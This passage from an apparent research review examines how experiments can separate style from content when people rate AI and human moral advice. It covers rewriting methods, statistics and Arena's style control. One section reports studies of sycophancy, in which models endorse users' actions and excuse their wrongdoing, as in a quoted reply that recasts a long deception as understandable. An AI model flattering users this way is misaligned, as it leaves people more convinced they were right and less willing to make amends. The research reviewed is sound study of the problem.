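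The interaction is also much harder to measure than the average effects. If ratings are independent and equally spread in all four combinations, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average style effect. Establishing an interaction of 0.3 as firmly as a style effect of 0.95 would therefore take about forty times as many ratings, since (2 × 0.95 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 40. An experiment could show whether style matters more than content without showing whether each strengthens the other.

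### The experiments that come closest

No published experiment appears to have fully exchanged style and content between human and AI moral answers. The closest is *When AI Gives Advice*, in which Harsh Kumar and colleagues ask whether AI advice on well-being appeals to people mainly because of its style or because of content that human advice could borrow. For 25 Reddit posts, they took GPT-4o's reply and the top-rated human comment. A language model then made two edited versions of each, one after looking for gaps in the advice on its own and one following feedback from people whose jobs involve giving advice. Another 49 people with such jobs ranked the four edited versions without knowing their origin.

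Human comments that the model had edited without human help ranked highest overall. When raters considered long-term benefit, GPT-4o's replies edited in the same way ranked first. So human advice could compete with AI advice once a model had edited it, which suggests that the original human ideas weren't a major disadvantage.

But the editing changed more than style. Kumar and colleagues told the model to make minimal edits and keep the original voice, yet the human comments edited by the model alone grew from an average of 113 words to 317. A model used to find gaps in advice will also tend to fill them with new advice. The human comments edited with expert feedback averaged only 120 words, and they came last in both rankings. The experiment therefore varies both the source of the first draft and the kind of editing, but the editing doesn't separate style from content.

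Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, had people and a language model write relationship texts, including advice, with or without instructions to sound human. This varied author and style instruction separately, but the writers composed their own texts, so the content could change too. Readers judged who had written each text, not how good it was. The instruction made the model's texts harder to identify but made no difference for the human ones. In a later study, Kleinberg and colleagues found that models could write with empathy without sounding human, and vice versa. "Human style" therefore covers several things, and experimenters have to specify which of them the rewriting should transfer.

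*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read advice about a moral dilemma, whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The researchers varied whether the advice was for or against the sacrifice, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor", which made eight combinations. They therefore varied the content and the reader's belief about the source, but not the style.

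Garcia and colleagues did not test human content in two styles, but *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) did so for scientific writing. Readers compared texts by people with a language model's paraphrases of them. They tended to favour the paraphrases for clarity and excitement, but still preferred the human original for a substantial share of the texts. If the same is true of moral answers, AI style could raise ratings on average and still lower them on many dilemmas.

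### How rewriting errors distort the result

The easiest way to run a crossed experiment is to rewrite answers only for the two mixed combinations and use the original answers for the other two. Any side effects of rewriting then appear only in the mixed answers. Suppose rewriting lowers an answer's rating by 0.2 points because it disturbs the flow. In the invented table, human content in AI style would fall from 4.8 to 4.6, and AI content in human style from 4.3 to 4.1.

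The average effects would still be 0.95 and 0.45, since the error lowers the style effect for human content and raises it equally for AI content. But the interaction would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, and researchers would wrongly conclude that good reasons and good prose strongly reinforce each other.

Rewriting errors also distort the averages when they are larger in one direction. For example, short, plain rewrites of AI answers may lose some reasons, while formal rewrites of human answers keep them all. If the missing reasons lower ratings by 0.4 points, AI content in human style gets 3.9 instead of 4.3. The average style effect rises to 1.15 and the content effect falls to 0.25. Style then seems to explain 82% of the gap instead of 68%, but the increase comes from the missing reasons.

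A rewrite that doesn't change the style enough causes the opposite error. *Small Is Enough* (2026) tests small add-ons to language models that rewrite AI-edited text in a particular user's style. Other language models rated how AI-like the paragraphs were from 0 to 10. The human paragraphs averaged 3.47, the AI-edited ones 6.85 and the rewritten ones 5.34, so rewriting closed only about 45% of the gap between the AI-edited and human paragraphs. The models used the scale quite differently from one another, and human readers might give different ratings.

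If AI answers in the invented example also moved only 45% of the way to human style, and ratings fell in proportion, their average would be about 4.9 instead of 4.3. The average style effect would then be 0.65 and the content effect 0.75, so readers would wrongly conclude that content matters more than style, even though the coders had found every reason intact.

### Whether a light edit preserves meaning

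Abdulhai and colleagues found that even grammar corrections changed the meaning of essays in which 86 students argued for or against self-driving cars. Their finding seems to conflict with *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, in which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues conclude that core content survives rewriting.

Abdulhai and colleagues print an example of a grammar edit that changed an argument's content. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America is not ready. The edit reversed the premise, deleted "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient implementation. A reader would reasonably rate the edited argument lower, and an experimenter who assumed that only the style had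 changed would wrongly attribute the lower rating to style.

The request for grammar corrections came with an expert's feedback on the essay, which could include comments on its claims and evidence. The model may have acted on those comments, so the example doesn't show how it would handle a request only to fix the grammar. But the feedback is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Abdulhai and colleagues report that feedback helped limit how similar the models made the essays, and that emotional language changed more without it.

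Their word counts also show that the models' "minimal" edits were substantial, with 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the original drafts. Cutting pronouns may just make a text more formal, but it can also remove a reason the writer gave in the first person.

Sourati and colleagues had three earlier models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rewrite texts of many kinds, from Reddit stories to scientific abstracts. They compared each original with its rewrite using cosine similarity, which represents texts as vectors (lists of numbers) and equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The score was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. But the texts usually became more alike in writing complexity. When Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, for example, the variance of the complexity score fell by half.

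Both sets of results can be true, because a high similarity score is compatible with a noticeable shift. If we scale each list of numbers to a length of 1, a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to this distance between the texts:

√(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

If two students' essays on self-driving cars have a similarity of 0.93, they are about 0.37 apart. A rewrite that had a similarity of 0.95 to its original would have moved almost that far. If every rewrite moved in the same direction, the whole set could end up in a region that contained none of the students' original essays, which is what Abdulhai and colleagues found.

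The two teams also examined movement differently. Sourati and colleagues compared each text with its rewrite. Abdulhai and colleagues mapped the essays along the two directions in which they varied most. A shift that many edits share stands out on such a map, even if it is small compared with all the differences the map omits. Their essays were also arguments on a single topic, where a change of position matters more than in a story.

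Neither measure shows whether a rewritten moral answer still gives the same verdict for the same reasons. Removing "not" from a forty-word answer can reverse its verdict, but the similarity score may remain high because almost every word is still there. Replacing every long word with a short one could lower the score without changing the argument. Similarity scores can help find rewrites that went badly wrong, but people still have to read the ones that pass.

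Sourati and colleagues also found a hint of how AI style might affect perceived quality. They trained programs to guess writers' traits, using texts by people who had completed psychological questionnaires. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the programs classed too many writers as having strong moral concerns and too few as highly empathic. Similarly, readers in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment found GPT-4 more virtuous than the students but no more compassionate.

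The resemblance is suggestive, but the programs weren't very accurate at inferring character. Those that predicted moral values scored 0.64 on the original texts, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for random guessing. The programs may also have responded to moral words that readers would overlook, or to changes in meaning introduced by the rewriting.

### Comparing one rewrite with another

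Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to correct for rewriting errors. They study reward models, which are programs that score answers as a stand-in for human preferences, to measure how much a single feature of an answer changes the score. They have a language model rewrite each text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. They then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original.

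They tested the method on film reviews, using a feature that shouldn't matter: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, such as one that began "It wsa great to see". The model changed the opening as instructed, but it also corrected the typos.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
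| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes it seem that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

For moral answers, a model would rewrite an AI answer in human style and then rewrite the result in AI style. The difference between the ratings of the two rewrites would estimate what AI style adds to the AI's content. Rewriting a human answer in AI style and then back in human style would estimate what it adds to the human's content. The second rewrite needn't add much cost, since Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite about 25,000 film reviews twice. Paying people to check that the meaning hasn't changed would cost far more.

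The repair works less well for the content effect. In each style, one author's answer would have been rewritten once and the other's twice. If the second rewrite degrades the content further, another round of rewriting would be needed to equalize the two.

Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two assumptions. One is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewriting. Correcting typos meets this condition if the model always does it. Rewriting moral answers may well violate it, because the model may add a caveat or an extra reason when it writes in AI style and cut them when it writes short, plain answers.

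The order of the changes then matters. If the first rewrite drops a reason from an AI answer, the second probably won't restore it, so both rewrites lack it and the loss cancels out when they are compared. But if the model adds a new reason when it returns to AI style, only the second rewrite has it, and the measured effect of style includes the value of that reason. Using more answers won't remove this error, because it goes in the same direction every time.

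The other assumption is that an unwanted change has the same effect on the score whatever the style. It fails in the invented table. Suppose both rewrites of the AI answers lose everything that made the AI's content better than the human's. The errors are identical, but comparing the rewrites gives a style effect of 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8, while AI style adds 1.1 to the AI's full content. The 0.8 correctly measures the value of style, but for a poorer set of reasons than the AI originally gave.

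This method therefore still needs blind coders. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective, though they found it fairly easy for features such as sentiment. A missing exception in a moral argument is harder to spot.

### People as rewriters and checkers

Human writers might avoid a language model's habits, but their rewriting isn't neutral either. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated explanations for end-of-life care written by physicians, by AI, and by AI with physicians' revisions. An estimated 85% of the revised texts' empathy scores were 4 or higher, compared with 43% for the physicians' texts and 42% for the AI's. If revision had only replaced the AI's style with a physician's, that share should have stayed near 43%. A careful second writer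 may therefore improve a text in ways that belong to neither original style.

In a crossed design, this would raise the ratings of the mixed answers, so it is safest to have the same writers produce all four versions from the lists of reasons. Researchers can include the original answers as a further check. If readers rate GPT-4's original answer and its new AI-style version about equally, the rewriting probably did little to improve or worsen the answer.

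*Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* describes a smaller exercise of this kind. Researchers rewrote an AI's drafts to produce three replies to a consumer dispute, with the same facts and legal advice but different amounts of empathy. Two researchers then rated every sentence on features such as reassurance and companionship. The replies were similar in length, at 318, 332 and 346 words. But the warmest one also invited the person to continue their story, so it added a request as well as warmth. Rating each sentence for warmth would confirm that the replies differed as planned, but it wouldn't rule out other differences.

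A result would be more convincing if people and models rewrote the answers separately. They are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so similar style effects from both would be unlikely to come from rewriting errors. *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (2025) tested 12 models and found that they altered moral language to varying degrees, depending on the editing task and the instructions, so researchers should try several models on a few answers before choosing one.

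Having a model check whether a rewritten answer kept its moral meaning would be risky. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people and four models rated the morality of behaviour in various scenarios, and their ratings of the original scenarios were nearly identical. After the researchers reworded the scenarios, the models' ratings followed the human ones less closely, although the drop was not statistically reliable for two of the four models. A model may therefore miss a change in wording that matters to readers, or flag one that doesn't.

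### How many dilemmas and answers

The style effect will vary between dilemmas, and adding readers can't make up for having too few dilemmas. Suppose the content effect averages 0.45, as in the invented table, but varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 1. With ten dilemmas and unlimited readers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.27 to 1.17, so the true effect could be zero. With 50 dilemmas, it would run from about 0.17 to 0.73.

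Answers to the same dilemma also vary, whether they come from one model or from several students. With *k* dilemmas and *m* answers from each source to each dilemma, the part of the uncertainty that comes from the materials is roughly:

variance = (variance between dilemmas ÷ *k*) + (variance between answers ÷ *km*)

Collecting more answers to the same dilemmas reduces only the second term, while adding dilemmas reduces both. With 100 answers from each source, 100 dilemmas with one answer each will usually give a more precise average than ten dilemmas with ten answers each. Some dilemmas should still have several answers, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether AI style suits the dilemma or just one answer to it.

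How researchers choose the answers matters as much as how many they use. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), an experiment on advice that encourages honesty or dishonesty, coders screened human and AI texts by the same rules, such as whether each gave clear advice. The researchers then chose 20 acceptable texts of each kind at random, 80 in all. Aharoni and colleagues instead picked the best of the students' answers and kept GPT-4's first. Choosing at random after a common screening makes it clearer that the results apply to any answer that would pass the same screening. But the 2023 experiment's screening also required a minimum Grammarly score. A crossed experiment should avoid such a rule because it removes some of the differences in style under study.

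The analysis must treat the dilemmas as a sample too. In their first study, Kumar and colleagues chose 50 posts at random from 300. Their statistical model allowed some posts to attract higher ratings than others, but treated the AI's lead as the same for every post. An experimenter who wants to know whether a style effect would appear with new dilemmas has to let that effect vary between dilemmas, or the confidence interval will usually be too narrow.

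### Bullet points and pictures

Researchers could avoid much of the rewriting by showing readers only the lists of reasons, as bullet points in the same plain wording. The difference between the ratings of the human and AI lists would then estimate the content effect in a third style. This effect might not match the effect in human prose or the effect in AI prose, which already differ in the invented example (0.3 and 0.6).

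Lists would disadvantage some kinds of reasoning. An answer might weigh a promise against a friend's safety and explain why safety matters more in this case. In bullet points, the two may look equally important, and the explanation that connects them is easy to lose. Readers may also count the points, which would favour GPT-4 in the robbery example, where it lists four reasons and the student lists three.

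The lists could also improve on what Aharoni and colleagues proposed, which was to use illustrations, because one illustrator who didn't know the sources could draw both sets of reasons in the same style. Rights would still be hard to draw, because a picture of a frightened man with a gun pointed at him could illustrate GPT-4's right to safety or the student's point about harm equally well.

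## Experiments that vary the tone or the substance of advice

Fully swapping the style and content of AI and human answers takes a lot of rewriting. In a simpler experiment, researchers change one feature of the advice, such as its friendliness or its verdict, and keep the rest as constant as they can. This can show that the feature matters to readers, or that it matters less than people assumed. It can't show how much of the gap between AI and human answers comes from style and how much from content, because it leaves out some of the four combinations of AI or human style with AI or human content.

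### A warm chatbot and an efficient one

Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao varied a chatbot's tone in an experiment described in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). The 447 participants came from a Chinese survey platform and were mostly young, urban and well educated. Each first chatted with the chatbot about personal stress for 20 turns, which took about six minutes. The "warm" chatbot expressed care and used emojis, while the "competent" one was formal and efficient.

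Participants then read a moral dilemma that involved either harm without risk of death or a matter of life and death. The chatbot gave a pre-written recommendation that either accepted harm to one person to save more people (a utilitarian answer) or refused to cause harm on principle (a deontological one). The two tones, two levels of severity and two recommendations made eight conditions, with about 56 people in each. Tone is part of the answer's style and the recommendation is its content, while severity is a property of the dilemma.

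Participants used seven-point scales to rate the chatbot's perceived moral agency, perceived moral emotion and trustworthiness. Perceived moral agency meant whether the chatbot seemed to make deliberate choices and could be held accountable for them. Perceived moral emotion meant whether it seemed to feel concern for others. Trustworthiness covered competence, benevolence and integrity.

Tone alone did not strongly affect how much agency or emotion people saw in a chatbot. Its effect depended on the dilemma. When the stakes were low, people credited the warm chatbot with more moral emotion and generally trusted it more. When lives were at stake, they credited the competent chatbot with more agency and more emotion, particularly if it recommended the utilitarian trade-off.

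An average effect near zero can therefore result from two opposite effects that cancel out. For example, if a warm tone raised perceived emotion by 0.4 points in mild dilemmas and lowered it by 0.4 points in grave ones, the average effect would be zero even though tone mattered in both. These numbers are invented because Dolan reports the direction of the effects but not their size. By a standard calculation, a study of 447 people has about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.27 standard deviations, so a large average effect of tone is unlikely.

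The same tone can help in a serious case and hurt in a milder one, which makes it more plausible that GPT-4's formal tone in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment helped it more with the robbery than with breaches of convention. But Zhang and Zhao compared different levels of harm and did not compare harm with breaches of convention.

Changing the chatbot's tone may also have changed the content of its advice. Participants formed their impression of the chatbot over 20 turns about stress, and a chatbot with a sympathetic tone probably gives different help from one with an efficient tone. Some people may have trusted the chatbot on the dilemma because it had just been useful.

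The recommendation itself also had an effect. People attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save others, perhaps because they took this as concern for the people who would be saved. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies with over 2,600 participants in total. In these studies, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, particularly when the AI gave utilitarian advice. The two findings are compatible, because the first concerns how much feeling people attribute to an adviser and the second concerns how much they trust it.

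Surveys can't separate the effect of tone from that of other impressions as experiments can. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, asked 758 people to imagine taking moral dilemmas to a chatbot. Those who found such systems more likeable and intelligent also thought them more moral, as the style explanation predicts. But the study didn't vary the chatbot's likeability, and people who think well of AI may rate it highly on every question.

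### Practical suggestions in messages of comfort

Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Durham, including Yuhui Chen, Belén López-Pérez and Sarah Walker, studied what makes AI messages comforting. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) summarises their five studies, which had 1,233 participants. People read messages about everyday troubles, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house, without being told whether ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a human had written them.

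In one experiment, 390 people imagined a situation involving anger, fear or sadness and read one reply. Walker and López-Pérez report in CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person* that readers rated the AI's messages as more supportive than human ones for anger and fear, with no reliable difference for sadness. In the fear scenario, AI messages also increased readers' calm more than human ones did, but they did not reduce their fear more.

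The researchers then tested two possible causes. One was emotional validation, with phrases such as "I totally understand why you feel sad". Adding or removing these phrases made no difference to how helpful the messages were. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, a preprint of the research, reports 196 participants for this test. If half of them read messages with validation and half without, a difference smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations would not have reached significance, so a modest benefit is still possible.

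The other candidate was "actionable support", meaning a specific suggestion the person can carry out, such as a breathing exercise or a particular way to rethink a setback. The preprint reports one experiment on this, with 188 participants, and Walker and López-Pérez describe two. Messages with such suggestions were more comforting whether a person or an AI had written them. When the human messages offered comparable help, readers found them just as supportive as the AI's.

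That last result is good evidence that content matters, because it comes close to one of the missing combinations. When the human messages included the kind of suggestion the AI usually makes, the AI's advantage disappeared. If readers had mainly liked the AI's prose, they should still have preferred its messages. But describing a breathing exercise usually makes a message longer and may make it look more careful. Also, finding no difference among fewer than 200 people does not prove that the two kinds of message were equally good.

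Validation is harder to classify as tone or substance. Telling someone that you understand their sadness is mostly tone, because it offers no reason and recommends nothing. In a moral answer, nearly the same words can amount to a verdict. In the research on agreeable chatbots that HealthDay (2026) describes, an AI replied to a person who had hurt a little sister's feelings by leaving her out of a party. The reply began "It makes sense that you wanted to have a gathering with your friends", and added that this didn't mean the person cared for her any less. It acknowledges the person's wish and also excuses leaving her out. The Manchester and Durham finding that validation makes little difference therefore can't be applied directly to moral advice.

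The finding about practical help applies best to questions about what to do, and it is consistent with Appiah doing better on the dilemmas where he gave clear directions. It applies less well to the robbery, where nobody is asking the student or GPT-4 what to do next. Neither answer can offer a practical step, so the nearest equivalent may be a reason that fits the details of the case.

Ratings are also a more direct measure of success for comforting messages than for moral answers. A message meant to comfort has succeeded if the reader feels comforted, but a reader may be satisfied with a bad moral answer.

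### Advice that takes the reader's side

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them, gives the clearest evidence that readers can prefer content for bad reasons. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants on how such endorsement affects the people who receive it.

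In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had judged the opposite. Participants read a reply that took one side or the other. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much each outcome changed when the reply took the user's side, in points on seven-point scales (0 to 7 for trust).

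| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
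| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the agreeable replies as better and their source as more moral. They also became more convinced that they had done nothing wrong and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

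The way the researchers produced the replies makes the first experiment unusually relevant to the dispute over style. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the agreeable replies were GPT-4o's own. For the disapproving ones, GPT-4o rewrote them to follow the arguments of the Reddit user who had condemned the act, but in the style of its original reply. In the notation used earlier, the comparison is approximately:

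Y(AI style, AI content) − Y(AI style, human content) ≈ 0.64

In these four cases, readers preferred the AI's content to a person's when both were written in the AI's prose, so the preference came from content rather than style. But the researchers chose the four conflicts because the model and the Reddit users disagreed about them, so 0.64 is not an estimate of how much content matters in moral answers generally.

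An exploratory analysis found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, yet readers rated these replies more highly. Leaving out that person's view is a serious omission when the question is whether you have wronged them, so readers' preference does not mean that the AI's reasoning was better.

The live chat doesn't depend on a Reddit verdict, so it is less open to the objection that Reddit users aren't moral authorities and that GPT-4o may have been right about the four conflicts. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse. Neither verdict could be a response to the facts, because both were fixed before the user had described anything. People still found the favourable one more trustworthy and of higher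 quality.

The live chat has the opposite weakness, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have behaved reasonably and had good grounds to give a low rating to a chatbot that condemned them. That can't easily explain the results of the first two experiments, where a large community had already found the person at fault. Together, the results make it hard to believe that readers rated answers highly for their sound judgment.

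None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so part of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking being told off rather than liking being told they are right. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

An agreeable reply needn't sound like flattery. HealthDay quotes a model's reply to someone who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The reply called the person's actions "unconventional" and said they seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution". It excuses a long deception in the vocabulary of an impartial counsellor. Participants in the experiments thought the agreeable and disapproving chatbots were equally objective. The formal style may have made a biased verdict look impartial, though nobody tested the same verdict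 in blunter words.

Taking the reader's side can't explain every preference for AI answers. The readers in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment had no stake in whether a gunman was wrong, and both answers condemned him. Taking the reader's side could have mattered more in the Wharton experiments, where people who rated single answers imagined that the dilemma was their own. It may also help explain why models do well against advice columnists. Cheng and colleagues' general advice questions included some from Howe and colleagues' comparison with ten columns. Across all the general advice questions, the models endorsed what the person had done or planned 48% more often than the human advisers did.

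### How much a friendly tone added

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend while keeping its content, so each conflict had four replies, with each of the two verdicts given in both tones.

A friendly tone had no reliable effect on whether people thought they were in the right, how willing they were to make amends or how they rated the reply's quality. But the experiment could have missed a small effect, such as a quarter-point change in the quality rating. The 95% confidence interval for the verdict's effect on quality ran from 0.30 to 0.97, about a third of a point either side of the estimate. With groups of similar size, the margin for tone would be about the same.

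Tone seemed to affect moral trust, but only in combination with the verdict. The published article gives an interaction of −0.57, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. The preprint reports that figure for the likelihood of returning and gives −0.63 for moral trust, along with +0.41 for the friendly tone itself. If the preprint's analysis used the neutral, disapproving reply as its baseline, a friendly tone raised moral trust by 0.41 points when the reply criticised the user and lowered it by 0.22 points (0.41 − 0.63) when the reply agreed. A friendly tone may make criticism easier to forgive, a benefit that would not apply when the reply tells users they were right. The evidence is thin, but the pattern resembles Zhang and Zhao's finding that whether a tone works well depends on what it accompanies.

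These experiments count against the idea that AI answers do well because they sound warm. They are much weaker evidence about polish, because GPT-4o wrote both the friendly and the neutral replies, and both were presumably fluent, grammatical and well organised. The student who wrote that a robbery had "affected the other man immensely" differed from GPT-4 in just those respects, and comparing two sets of fluent replies can't show how much they matter.

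### High ratings without a change in behaviour

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people act differently on advice they rate highly. Participants in a £97 lottery decided how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no advice. The analysis covers 572 people, including the human advisers.

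The researchers told all participants truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a person. The AI's high ratings are more striking because people in earlier experiments had usually rated AI advice lower when they knew its source. But only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they were doing so. The main results were the same when the researchers excluded those who didn't believe it.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser |
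|---|---|---|
| Perceived rationality (1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Perceived sycophancy (1–7) | 5.68 | 4.81 |
| Adviser's words per conversation | 525 | 64.5 |
| Average amount suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 |
| Average final donation | £25.80 | £28.30 |

The differences in rationality and trustworthiness are large, at 0.98 and 0.92 standard deviations. The AI also gave more content than the human advisers. It was more likely to share facts about the charity, say how it would split the money and justify its recommendation. The difference was largest for justification, where the AI's odds were almost ten times those of the human advisers.

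This experiment doesn't isolate style or content, because the AI wrote eight times as many words as the human advisers and its advice differed in fluency, information, reasoning and agreement with the user. The human advisers were also strangers with no particular reason to try hard. The researchers give "yes exactly" as an example of a low-effort answer, and a participant who got that reply after asking about the charity would reasonably prefer almost any adviser who answered the question.

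Donations did not differ reliably between the groups. People without advice gave £30.40 on average, slightly more than either advised group. Based on the published statistics, the 95% confidence interval for donations after AI advice compared with human advice runs from roughly £8 less to £3 more. A small effect in either direction is therefore possible, but not one as large as the difference in ratings.

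One possible explanation is that the AI and the human advisers suggested almost the same amount when they named one, so even a much more trusted adviser had little chance of producing a different donation. When asked directly how to divide the money, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it adapted to the person it was talking to. It affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for human advisers. Advice that endorses an existing plan gives people little reason to change it, and the amount participants had in mind before the conversation accounted for about 69% of the remaining variation in what they finally gave.

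In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the replies gave opposite verdicts and people's judgments changed a lot. Their second experiment separates ratings from influence more directly. Everyone read the same texts, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The human label raised rated quality by 0.64 points and moral trust by 1.09, but had no reliable effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends.

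Advice can also influence people without giving them reasons. In December 2022, researchers asked ChatGPT in several ways whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports an experiment that used three answers of each kind. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports a later experiment in which the advice still influenced people when the argument was removed. The researchers concluded that people facing a dilemma welcome any answer that gets them out of it. If so, the quality of an argument may affect how people rate advice more than whether they take it.

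In *Increased morality through social communication or decision situation worsens the acceptance of robo-advisors*, participants thought a robot adviser more moral when it spoke sociably than when it spoke functionally, but they did not find it more trustworthy or intelligent. Perceiving the robot as more moral was associated with following its recommendations less often, so the sociable style may have weakened its influence.

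## Adjusting preference data statistically for length and style

Rewriting answers to isolate one feature is slow and can change more than the writer intends. Researchers can instead leave the answers alone and use style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates which answers people would prefer if measured features, such as length, were equal. The best-known example comes from Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. The research group LMSYS started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena. Its users ask about any topic and compare one AI with another, but the same method could adjust votes between a model's moral answer and a person's.

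### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast when the names are already visible don't count towards the ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected more than 240,000 votes in its first months.

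Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

log-odds of preferring A to B = score of A − score of B

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. They are 0 when the chances are even and about 0.41 when A wins 60% of the time. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the scores of A and C differ by about 0.81, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. Arena can therefore rank two models that have rarely been compared directly. Logistic regression finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

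### Length and layout as extra terms

These scores reward whatever wins votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) imagines one model that gives accurate but terse answers and another that gives weaker answers with a lot of detail and attractive formatting. An ordinary score can't show which of the two is better in substance. LMSYS therefore added style to the formula:

log-odds of preferring A = difference in model scores + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

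It measured four features: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the style difference is:

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable.

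The regression can estimate the model scores and the style coefficients from the same votes because a model's answer is sometimes longer than its rival's and sometimes shorter. If models tend to do better when their answers are longer, the length coefficient is positive, and the scores no longer include that advantage.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS rescaled by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time.

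The coefficient for lists was much higher, at 0.111, when LMSYS left length out of the formula. Longer answers presumably contain more lists, so that coefficient included part of the effect of length. A coefficient therefore reflects both the feature itself and anything that tends to accompany it and isn't in the formula.

### How the rankings moved in 2024

Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, so the table is useful only as a record of what the adjustment did. Models could share a rank when their scores were too close to separate.

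| Model | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models that had shared sixth place ended up between fourth and eighteenth. Two small models fell furthest, which suggests that their style had made them look as good as much larger ones. But the leader stayed first, so its popularity did not depend on longer or more heavily formatted answers.

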